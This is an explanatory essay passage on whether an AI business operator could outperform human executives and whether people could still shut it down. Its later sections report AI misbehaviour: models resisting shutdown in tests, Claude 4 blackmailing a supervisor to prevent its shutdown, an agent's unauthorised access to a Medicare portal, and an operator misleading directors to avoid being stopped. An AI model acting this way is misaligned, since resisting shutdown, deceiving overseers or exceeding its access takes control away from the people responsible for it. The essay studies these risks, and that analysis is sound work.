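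Highly able people can also be much more likely to run large companies even when the average ability of company heads is modest. Adams and colleagues found that 17% of the heads of large companies were in the top 4% for cognitive ability. A man in that top group was about five times as likely to run a large company as a man outside it, since (0.17/0.04) ÷ (0.83/0.96) is about 4.9.

The test is also too coarse to identify exceptional people. Everyone in the top 4% gets a 9, so the cleverest boy in a class of 25 would typically have the same score as the cleverest in the country.

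Researchers disagree about whether intelligence stops mattering among top earners. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) studied about 59,000 Swedish men in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*. According to Fortune (2023), cognitive ability scores rose with wages only up to about 600,000 kronor a year, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them. The researchers concluded that family resources or luck probably explain extreme success better than ability does.

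In a preliminary draft of *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), however, Terviö found that average ability in Finnish records rose faster, not slower, towards the top of the earnings scale. Among the top 1% of earners, 29% had the highest possible test score. Terviö could not explain why the Finnish and Swedish results differed. Among Swedish chief executives, Adams and colleagues also found that pay kept rising steadily with cognitive ability, even when they divided the top 4% into smaller groups. The evidence that extra intelligence stops being useful within the human range is therefore weak.

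A study of humans cannot show what ability beyond the human range would achieve. A study of couriers who deliver on foot might find that the fastest runners earn little more than the rest, because all of them spend much of the day finding addresses and waiting at doors. But the study would be a poor guide to what a courier could earn with a van.

Also, unlike a man with a high test score, the business-only system is good at business by definition. The Swedish data are more useful for judging whether making an AI cleverer in general would make it a great manager. They suggest that other qualities matter at least as much, since the psychologist's rating predicted who became a chief executive nearly twice as strongly as cognitive ability did. Barak and Edelman add that many leaders succeed in one setting and then fail in a seemingly similar one. If that is common, management may involve less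 transferable skill than chess does, and an AI that beat everyone at shipping might not beat everyone at retailing.

### How much a chief executive matters

If a firm's results hardly depend on who runs it, then even a far better manager would struggle to win the ten-year contest. Economists have tried to measure how much results depend on managers by following executives who move between firms, as Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar did in 2003. If profits or borrowing change in the same way wherever an executive goes, that executive is probably part of the reason.

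Adams and colleagues applied the method in Sweden and found statistically significant differences between executives. The military scores explained at most about 3% of these differences. Executives with higher cognitive scores had slightly worse operating results, though this may be because struggling firms look for more able managers.

Luck can easily look like skill in such studies. Suppose profits varied from year to year purely by chance and every executive stayed for five years. Some executives would happen to have more good years than others, so a simple breakdown would credit executives with about a fifth of the variation in profits, although none of them had any effect. Statistical tests can correct for this if each year's luck is independent. But luck in business often lasts, because a popular product tends to sell well for several years, and the correction is then too small.

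Boards also tend to replace the chief executive after they have decided to change direction, so a new policy may be the board's. Adams and colleagues cite a 2013 critique of the method by Fee, Hadlock and Pierce alongside the studies that use it. Other economists studied what happens to firms when the chief executive is in hospital. Illness is seldom connected to a company's plans, so this is better evidence that chief executives matter. But it compares having a leader with temporarily not having one, whereas the ten-year contest compares a good leader with a better one.

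Even a small effect on results can decide which firm does better. If executives account for 10% of the variation in firms' ten-year results, one who is two standard deviations better than a rival would outperform that rival about 68% of the time. If they account for only 2%, that falls to about 58%. In either case, observers would need many contests to tell skill from luck.

### Why very clever people seldom rule

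In a 2017 essay arguing against an intelligence explosion, Chollet pointed out that most people with exceptionally high IQs lead ordinary lives. He argued that achievement also depends on a person's circumstances, education and character, and on the tools and knowledge their culture provides. He concluded that making one mind much more intelligent would not increase its impact in proportion, because these other factors would limit it.

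Barak and Edelman similarly argue that the crucial difference between Archimedes and Newton was that Newton lived later and had more knowledge to build on, not that he was smarter. They also doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion, since an adult can fail to talk a child into giving up a toy. AI's recent success against champion debaters suggests that they underestimated the room for improvement.

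Chollet is right that ability needs opportunity, but the ordinary lives of many people with very high IQs are weak evidence that ability matters little. About one person in 2,300 has an IQ above 150, which is around 3.5 million people worldwide. Even if people from this group led all of the roughly 200 national governments, more than 99.99% of the group would not be leading a country, and many of them would not want to.

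"In proportion" is also hard to interpret. IQ scores only rank people, so nobody can say how much more someone with an IQ of 160 should achieve than an average person.

Chollet's argument better explains why an AI with superb judgement might achieve little on its own, but the operator version starts with some of the opportunities that most clever people lack, including capital, a bank account and staff. There is some historical evidence on whether it could turn these into power over more than its own firm.

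### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In an essay for AI Impacts, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes three commanders who conquered large territories in the early sixteenth century with very small forces of their own.

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest and took the emperor hostage. He then defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs drove him out of the city, killing many of his men, but he returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors and captured the city.

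Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He too seized the emperor and ruled through him for a time. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, but by 1513 he had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo thinks better technology was only part of the explanation. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's weapons, and the training to use them, would have conquered Mexico. He attributes the rest to strategy and diplomacy, such as knowing whom to recruit and when a broken promise would go unpunished. But he doesn't think these men were geniuses, since it would be a strange coincidence for one small region to produce so many at once. He thinks they had experience that their opponents lacked. Pizarro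 could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for more than a century.

The three conquests are therefore poor evidence of what exceptional talent can do, but better evidence that a moderate advantage can grow. Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory wins allies for the next battle. Such a conqueror never has to be stronger than everyone else combined, a level of strength close to Bostrom's standard for a superpower. Kokotajlo also suggests that an AI takeover might begin as a conflict between two groups of humans, one with AI advisers, and that those advisers would end up as the real rulers of the winning side. Even the adviser version could then gain power without holding any accounts or commanding anyone.

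### Allies, disease and weapons

Native allies made up at least 98% of the army that took Tenochtitlan. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one participant cites Matthew Restall's book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* to argue that these allies were pursuing their own interests. They were hostile to one another and looked for partners against whichever local power was strongest. The conquerors also left most native rulers and tribute systems in place for years. On this reading, Cortés joined a rebellion as much as he led one, although the Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies and came to dominate the region.

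The most common objection is that disease, mainly smallpox and other Old World infections, caused the collapse of American societies, and several historians regard it as the main reason. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and fled the city, that it killed his allies too, and that it played no part in Afonso's success. He accepts that the disease may have caused disorder the Spanish could exploit. His critics think that an epidemic on that scale kills soldiers and also leaves a state unable to organise a defence, because most of its officials and commanders are dead.

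Others say Kokotajlo underestimates Spanish weapons and armour. He answers that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that the expedition was nearly wiped out several times. Horses and ocean-going ships are harder to dismiss. Local armies had no time to learn how to stop a cavalry charge, and Afonso's campaign depended on ships that Kokotajlo himself considers better than the enemy's.

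Stories of Spanish cunning also come partly from the Spanish. *The Aztec Empire*, a student history article by Gardiner, says the conquerors' own accounts presented the campaign as a just war. Cortés's expedition was illegal, so he had a strong motive to make himself look indispensable.

Disease can't explain Afonso's victories, and technology alone probably can't explain the victories of any of the three men. Kokotajlo therefore has good grounds for saying that a small force can sometimes win control of a much larger society, but his evidence doesn't show how much strategy contributed. He also mentions perhaps a dozen expeditions that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

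The British East India Company is a closer precedent for a system that is good at business. In 1757 its officer Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal after persuading Mir Jafar, the commander of the ruler's army, to change sides. Within ten years the company was collecting Bengal's taxes, which shows that a trading company can become a government. But the East India Company already had soldiers and the backing of the British state. The operator version has neither, and it works in countries whose courts and police can seize its property.

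### Where the comparison with a gifted person fails

An AI as skilled as a brilliant executive would have advantages that no person has:

- Its owners could run many copies that share what they learn, while a firm that loses a brilliant executive loses most of that person's judgement too.
- It could work 168 hours a week, nearly three times as long as an executive who works 60.
- It could give important jobs to its own copies. A human leader has to trust deputies who may misunderstand the plan, disagree with it or want the leader's job.

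The conquistadors repeatedly fought one another. Pizarro's men fought a civil war while still putting down native rebellions. Copies of an AI with the same goal should have less reason to fight each other. But if each copy wanted to enrich its own branch of a business, they might compete as fiercely as human managers do.

A gifted person has other advantages. She can sign a lease in her own name, whereas Andon Labs had to sign the lease for Luna's shop. She has a body, so she can walk through a factory, notice idle machines and talk to workers who would never put a complaint in writing. She may also have friends and colleagues who trust her because she kept her word when it was against her interests. Cortés and Pizarro probably got their first audiences partly because they claimed to represent a powerful king.

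An operator version could get some of this through the people it employs, and it might earn trust by paying its bills for years. But its reputation would be unusually fragile, because a supplier cheated by one copy would have reason to distrust every other copy. When a human manager cheats a supplier, the supplier may still deal with her colleagues.

### One executive and a thousand copies

Suppose a retail chain has 1,000 shops that each face 100 difficult decisions a year. Ordinary shop managers get 50% of them right, and one outstanding executive gets 60% right. If she works 3,000 hours a year and spends an hour on each decision, she can make 3,000 of the 100,000 decisions, and the managers must make the rest. Copies of an AI exactly as good as she is could run in every shop at once.

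The result depends on how much the decisions differ in importance. The table shows the share of the total value each arrangement captures, first if every decision matters equally and then if the executive's 3,000 decisions account for half of that value.

| Who decides | All decisions equally important | Her 3,000 decisions carry half the value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary managers alone | 50.0% | 50.0% |
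| The executive and ordinary managers | 50.3% | 55.0% |
| The executive and well-trained managers (57% right) | 57.1% | 58.5% |
| A thousand copies | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The copies do best in both cases, although no single copy is better than the executive. Their lead over her is large if she has ordinary managers, but small if she has good ones and concentrates on what matters most. At the rate Andon Labs paid for Luna, about $4,000 a month, the copies would cost $48 million a year, which could be more than the small lead is worth.

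Coordination among the copies would increase the lead. If one copy discovered that a supplier was delivering less than ordered, the other 999 could check their own deliveries the same day. But someone who found a trick that worked on one copy could try it on all of them. The newsroom staff who talked Claudius into giving away its stock, for example, could have used the same approach on 1,000 shops.

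Copies would help least with a single large decision, such as whether to expand abroad. A thousand copies might share the same mistaken beliefs and all give the same answer, which would still be right only 60% of the time.

### Whether the best individual is the right standard

Beating the best individual is too low a standard for calling the system superhuman at business, because no individual runs a large firm alone. In the example, the same executive captured 55% of the value with ordinary managers and 58.5% with good ones. An AI that beat her when she had ordinary managers might lose to her if she had good ones. The ten-year contest avoids this problem by comparing the system with the best management team and the firm that team can build.

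Beating the best individual is also a poor test of danger. An AI that only matched a good manager could still be a serious competitor, since many copies of it might outperform most firms. One that did beat the best individual might still have no more power than a well-run company, and societies have long lived with companies that can do far more than any one person. They can restrain companies partly because employees may refuse an order or report a crime. If a firm replaced its managers with copies of an AI, society would lose much of that protection, even if the AI were no better at business than the managers had been.

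A regulator would learn more from how many copies of an AI are running, and how much money and how many people they control, than from a contest between the AI and the world's best chief executive.

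## Whether humans can still switch such a system off

Knowing how many copies of an AI are running, and what they control, is of little use to a regulator who can't stop them. People who doubt that AI is dangerous often answer that someone could always pull the plug. For that to work, four conditions have to hold:

- Someone notices the problem in time to prevent most of the harm.
- That person, or someone they can reach quickly, has the authority to stop the system.
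- They have a technical means of stopping it that works.
- They can bear the cost of stopping it.

If each of the four conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all of them would hold only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ = 0.656). In practice they would often fail together. A firm that has handed all its decisions to an AI has probably also dismissed the managers who would have noticed a mistake and could have taken over.

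### Stopping the adviser and the operator

| Condition | Adviser version | Operator version |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices in time | The board sees every recommendation but may take years to learn that one was bad | Decisions take effect at once, and there are too many for people to read |
| Someone has the authority | The board can ignore the advice or cancel the service | The owners, a court or a regulator can order a stop, and a bank can freeze the accounts |
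| The means works | Closing the program is enough | Someone has to stop every copy and take over its contracts and payments |
| People can bear the cost | Managers go back to deciding unaided | The firm loses its whole management at once |

The adviser is easy to switch off, but the effects of its plans can remain. If the board borrowed heavily on its recommendation two years ago, cancelling the service won't repay the loan. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) makes a similar point about a machine that researchers keep in a cave with no internet connection. If they ask it for a cancer cure and inject the result into millions of people, the machine has affected the outside world. A board might also find it hard to stop listening to the adviser. AI can already out-persuade champion debaters, so directors who asked the adviser whether to cancel it would have trouble judging the answer.

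Switching off the system stops it making new decisions but leaves its earlier ones in force. Lorries are on the road, staff are waiting for instructions and bills fall due, so somebody has to take over the same day. The people with access to the computers may also work for another company and have no right to touch them without an order. A commentary in ITWeb argues that boards must establish who can halt an AI launch and whether staff can challenge unsafe decisions. The same applies to a system already in use, because otherwise a night-shift engineer might know how to stop it but be afraid to do so without permission.

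### Noticing in time

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI discovered the breach in a review it began after a separate incident in July. The Australian government says it first heard of the breach on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had not detected it. So for weeks, nobody who could have stopped the agent knew about the breach. The harm was minor, since the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records.

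Software can do serious damage before people work out how to stop it, even when they notice the problem within minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the trading firm Knight Capital, a faulty update left obsolete code active on one of the firm's eight order-handling servers on 1 August 2012. While trying to fill 212 small customer orders, the system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. The firm lost more than $460 million.

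Knight's staff had the authority to stop the system, which ran on the firm's own computers. But before the market opened, the system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them because the firm hadn't designed them as alerts. Once trading began, engineers tried to fix the fault while the system was still running. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, which made the problem worse.

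People would need to react faster than some current safety rules require. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern about a model's behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That may be quick enough for research, but Knight's entire loss took less than an hour.

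An automatic limit can be much faster. If Knight had set its system to stop after losing $5 million, trading would have stopped in about 30 seconds at the average rate of loss. The operator version could have similar limits on daily spending or borrowing. But automatic limits only catch harms that someone can define and measure in advance. A firm slowly ruining itself with a bad ten-year strategy might stay within every limit until it was too late to recover.

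### Why a system might avoid being switched off

Knight's software did nothing to keep itself running, but a system that plans ahead might, even if nobody had given it an instinct for survival. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes its co-author, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it is still running.

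Suppose the operator's only goal is to make its firm as valuable as possible after ten years. It expects the firm to be worth $80 million if it stays in charge and $50 million if humans take over in the third year. If there is a 20% chance that humans will take over, the expected loss is $6 million. By that goal alone, the operator should be willing to spend up to $6 million of the firm's money to eliminate the risk. It might do so by giving nervous directors better reports or by misleading them.

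The argument gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown, but other goals can outweigh that reason. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an AI may have many goals, possibly including respect for what people want. If the operator cared more about obeying its owners than about $30 million, it would let them take over. Thorstad adds that a catastrophe would frustrate most goals, so a system's usual reason to keep running may not apply when its actions are about to cause one. The conclusion that AI will resist shutdown in a catastrophe therefore depends on assumptions about which goals it has and how much each one matters to it.

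The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects better results if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably try to prevent the press. Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the effect of asking the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds in the street than leave it, but drops it when told to. He argues that an urgent request to shut down is likewise evidence that carrying on could do harm, and an AI that cares about avoiding harm should take it into account.

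One possible remedy is to train an AI to have no preference about how long it runs. Researchers including Thornley have done this with simple agents that collect coins on a grid. The agents collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they have, but choose more or less at random between a short run and a long one. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful, because they pass up the extra coins a longer run would bring. An AI operator trained in the same way wouldn't pay to prevent its own shutdown, but it might also let the contract for its computers lapse when a good manager would renew it.

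### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest a different remedy, building machines that are unsure what people want. In their game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but isn't certain what that is. It is considering an action that may be good or bad for the human, and it can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

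Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The robot can work out the expected value of each choice:

- Acting without asking yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off yields 0.
- Deferring to a human who knows the action's true value yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

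The robot therefore does best by leaving its off switch alone. Being switched off doesn't set back its goals, since humans do it only when its action would have done harm.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring yields 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e*, or 6 − 10*e*. If the human is wrong 10% of the time, deferring yields 5, still much better than acting. At 40% it yields 2, the same as acting, and beyond that the robot does better by ignoring the human.

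If the probability that the action is good is *p*, and *p* is at least one half, acting yields 10(2*p* − 1) and deferring yields 10(*p* − *e*). Deferring is better only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, which means the human must be less likely to make a mistake than the robot would be if it acted without deferring.

| Chance that the action is good | Acting without asking | Deferring to a human who never errs | Human error rate at which the advantage vanishes |
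|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

The business-only system has less reason to let its directors switch it off, because it is better at business than any board. Suppose it is 90% sure that a price rise is right, and the directors make mistakes on such questions 20% of the time. If a right decision gains 10 and a wrong one loses 10, acting yields 8 on average and asking the directors yields 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. The directors are better placed than the toddler on questions where the system has no special ability, such as how much risk the owners want to take. A well-designed system might therefore let the directors switch it off when they object to the firm's aims, but not when they object to its prices.

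The fixed error rate simplifies the original model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. That strengthens the case for deferring to them on important decisions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot without any uncertainty will disable its switch when the human is imperfectly rational.

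Designers can't solve the problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be useless. An AI manager that had no idea what its owners wanted would have to ask them about every invoice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of value from this uncertainty grows when the robot has more actions to choose from, and running a firm involves a great many.

### What the game leaves out

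The most important assumption is that the robot aims to benefit the human. If it instead gains 10 from the action regardless of how the action affects anyone else, it does best by disabling the switch, however wise the human is. A perfectly informed human would allow the action 60% of the time, so deferring would yield 6 on average, while acting without deferring would yield 10.

But the game also sets no penalty for disabling the switch, which may make control look harder than it is. If bypassing the human carried a penalty of more than 4, even the selfish version of the robot would do better to wait. An operator that ignored a stop order could lose its bank accounts, contracts and staff, a severe penalty for a system whose goal was to make its firm valuable.

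The game leaves out other factors that favour acting without asking. Its human answers at once, whereas a board might take two weeks to discuss a rival's price cut. If the delay lowered the payoff by 4, asking even a human who never made mistakes would be no better than acting immediately. The game also has only one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

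The human in the original game also knows everything that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. The computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only the person knows which. The AI has code written for one of the two systems, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

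| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person's best policy is to say yes on the new system and no on the old one, for an average result of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The person and the AI do better if the AI runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, which averages (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best arrangement therefore bypasses the person half the time, even though both are perfectly rational and have the same goal.

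The person and the AI could avoid this if either could tell the other everything, because the person could then make every decision with full information. But Garber and colleagues show that telling the human more, or allowing limited communication, sometimes makes the AI defer less. The AI operator would read every invoice, contract and complaint in the firm, while the firm's directors would read a summary. The directors couldn't learn everything the operator knew, and a slightly longer summary wouldn't necessarily make it more willing to wait for them.

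### Tests of present systems

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested whether language models resist being shut down. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would lead to their shutdown. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the instructions told them to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

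A team at Google DeepMind thinks the models resisted shutdown because their instructions were ambiguous. *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* reports that o3, o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting once the instructions clearly put shutdown first. In its written reasoning, Gemini often treated the warning as part of a puzzle. The team compares it to someone in an escape room who finds a key and hears a voice say that taking it will end the game. Many players would assume that the challenge was to get round the warning.

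A critic in the comments replies that the models still avoided shutdown because it would have prevented them from finishing their task, which is the kind of reasoning that worries people. The critic adds that clear instructions outweighed this reasoning without removing it, and that nobody can list in advance every undesirable thing that might help a system reach its goal. A member of the team answers that it matters where the goal came from. If it comes only from the model's instructions, they can also set limits, but a goal that the model carried from one task to the next would be much more dangerous.

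Ambiguity explains other results less well. In a fictional office scenario, Anthropic's Claude 4 threatened to reveal a supervisor's affair unless the supervisor cancelled its shutdown. Another commenter quotes Anthropic's finding that most models blackmailed someone in such scenarios even when they had no explicit goal and the planned replacement had the same aims. Anthropic suspected a mix of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

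*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a test that depends less on how a model interprets an order. The model judges whether a new system performs well enough to justify replacing an old one, answering once as the old system and once as the new one, with the same performance data. If it opposes the replacement only as the old system, its role has influenced its judgement.

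Newer models mostly stop when asked, if they can check who is asking. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into records of programming work and gave seven models a way to verify that each request came from the authorised operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. The worst result was 11.7%, for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on one set. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed no more than 0.3% of the time on any set.

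Even a low rate of disobedience matters when there are many copies. If a retail chain told 1,000 copies to stop, three would carry on at a rate of 0.3%, and 117 would at 11.7%. The staff could still shut off the computers running those copies, so a copy that disobeys an instruction to stop can't necessarily prevent its own shutdown.

Some of the failures look more like mistakes than refusals. In about a fifth of the non-compliant answers in tests based on real programmers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. Doubts about who sent the request can't explain all the other failures, because 61% of the failures in those sessions came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. The models often wrote that the task came first.

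Fable 5's rate rose from zero to 23% on one set of tasks when it had no way to verify requests, which may be sensible caution. Biyani and colleagues also hid false stop requests in files that the models had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one. A firm would not want competitors to be able to halt its AI operator with a forged message, so the firm's owners need a reliable way to prove who they are.

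The tests measure only whether an AI obeys a request to shut down once it receives one. Biyani and colleagues point out that an AI would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never asking. This is a serious gap for the business-only system, which would be more likely to convince the directors that everything was fine than to tamper with a computer.

### When stopping costs too much

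OpenAI showed in 2026 that a company can stop its own systems. In August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. In September it paused training of its most capable models again and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the second pause lasted 11 days.

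Stopping was disruptive but feasible. Help Net Security reports that the stricter security standards had caused significant costs and delays to research. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* drew attention to the competition, since a company that slows down may lose ground to one that doesn't. But these pauses affected only research and internal use. Switching off a system that thousands of other firms relied on for their daily management would be much harder.

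The cost of stopping can grow while the danger stays the same. Suppose keeping the operator for another year carries a 5% chance of a $100 million disaster, an expected loss of $5 million. In the first year, the firm still has its old managers and switching back would cost $2 million, so the owners should stop. By the fifth year, the managers have left and nobody else understands the supply contracts. Switching back would now cost $60 million, so the owners would carry on for financial reasons, even though they still have the legal right and the means to switch the operator off.

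Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend this kind of reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of that work, institutions will have less reason to look after people, and people will have less power to make them do so. This could happen without any machine seizing control, as each firm or government hands over tasks because its competitors have done so.

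A government could then be in the same position as the firm. If companies run by AI paid 60% of its taxes, shutting them all down would leave it unable to pay most of its teachers, nurses and police. It might afford a shutdown if other countries shut theirs down too, because its industries would not lose customers to foreign rivals. But such agreements are hard to reach, and each country would benefit from breaking them.

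People can depend on a system and still control it. No modern country could switch off its electricity for a month without disaster, yet people still decide how to run the grid. A firm that depends on AI management may also be able to replace one system with another. The danger is greater if all the available systems have the same fault, or if only the current one can run the business.

### The case that the switch holds

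An AI that runs a business needs a bank account, enforceable contracts and staff, and people control all of these as well as the data centres that AI runs on. If it loses access to its bank accounts, it can't pay for the computers it needs to run. Andon Labs held the lease on Luna's shop, so it could have closed the shop at any time.

The owners, the bank, the computer supplier, the regulator and the staff could each also stop the system on their own. If each had only a 50% chance of acting in time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.969). They wouldn't be fully independent, since a plausible explanation from the operator might satisfy all five. But the explanation would have to keep satisfying them for years, and suspicion at the bank alone could be enough to end the deception.

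The business-only system would also struggle to escape because it would need programmers to move it to computers its owners didn't control. The programmers might refuse or report it. Humans would also have AI tools, some much better at software than the system, to monitor its payments and messages. A profitable firm could probably afford this monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its own expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security.

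Thorstad's criticism of the theoretical arguments adds to this case. He also points out that Schlatter and colleagues' test involved no significant harm, and he thinks showing that an AI won't always do what people want falls far short of showing that it would ignore an emphatic warning of disaster.

However, banks and courts usually act only when someone gives them a reason. An operator that obeyed the law, paid its suppliers and made its owners rich would give them none. It could openly become indispensable to a city or an industry, and by the time people objected, the disruption from stopping it might be the main obstacle. Monitoring its payments would help little, because every payment could be legitimate.

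### Breadth, strategy or access

Knight's trading software had no breadth or strategic ability, but for 45 minutes its owners could not stop it. It could do so much damage because it had access to the firm's money and the stock exchange, and it traded faster than people could. Access also makes the operator harder to stop than the adviser. The ITWeb commentary argues that an unreliable AI with access, authority and too little oversight can cause major harm without any ambitions of its own.

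But Knight regained control the same morning, because the software did nothing to keep its access. An AI that was good at strategy could keep its access for much longer by reassuring directors, making itself useful to politicians and ensuring that a shutdown would hurt many people. It might also gain access that nobody meant to give it, which is why some writers watch for agents that are superhuman at strategy rather than broadly capable ones.

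A system's breadth of ability matters most because it affects how much the system still depends on people. One that could do the work of its operator's chemists, programmers and drivers would need to persuade fewer people and would be harder for its owners to replace. It would be less of a threat without the access it needs to use those abilities.

Gradual disempowerment could happen even with narrow systems that weren't especially good at strategy, if people gave enough of them control over enough things. Loss of control therefore seems to depend on access in every case, while strategic ability and breadth affect how long it lasts and how hard it is to reverse. Access is also the easiest of the three to limit, since a board can cap the operator's daily spending in an afternoon but can't remove its strategic ability without making it a worse manager.
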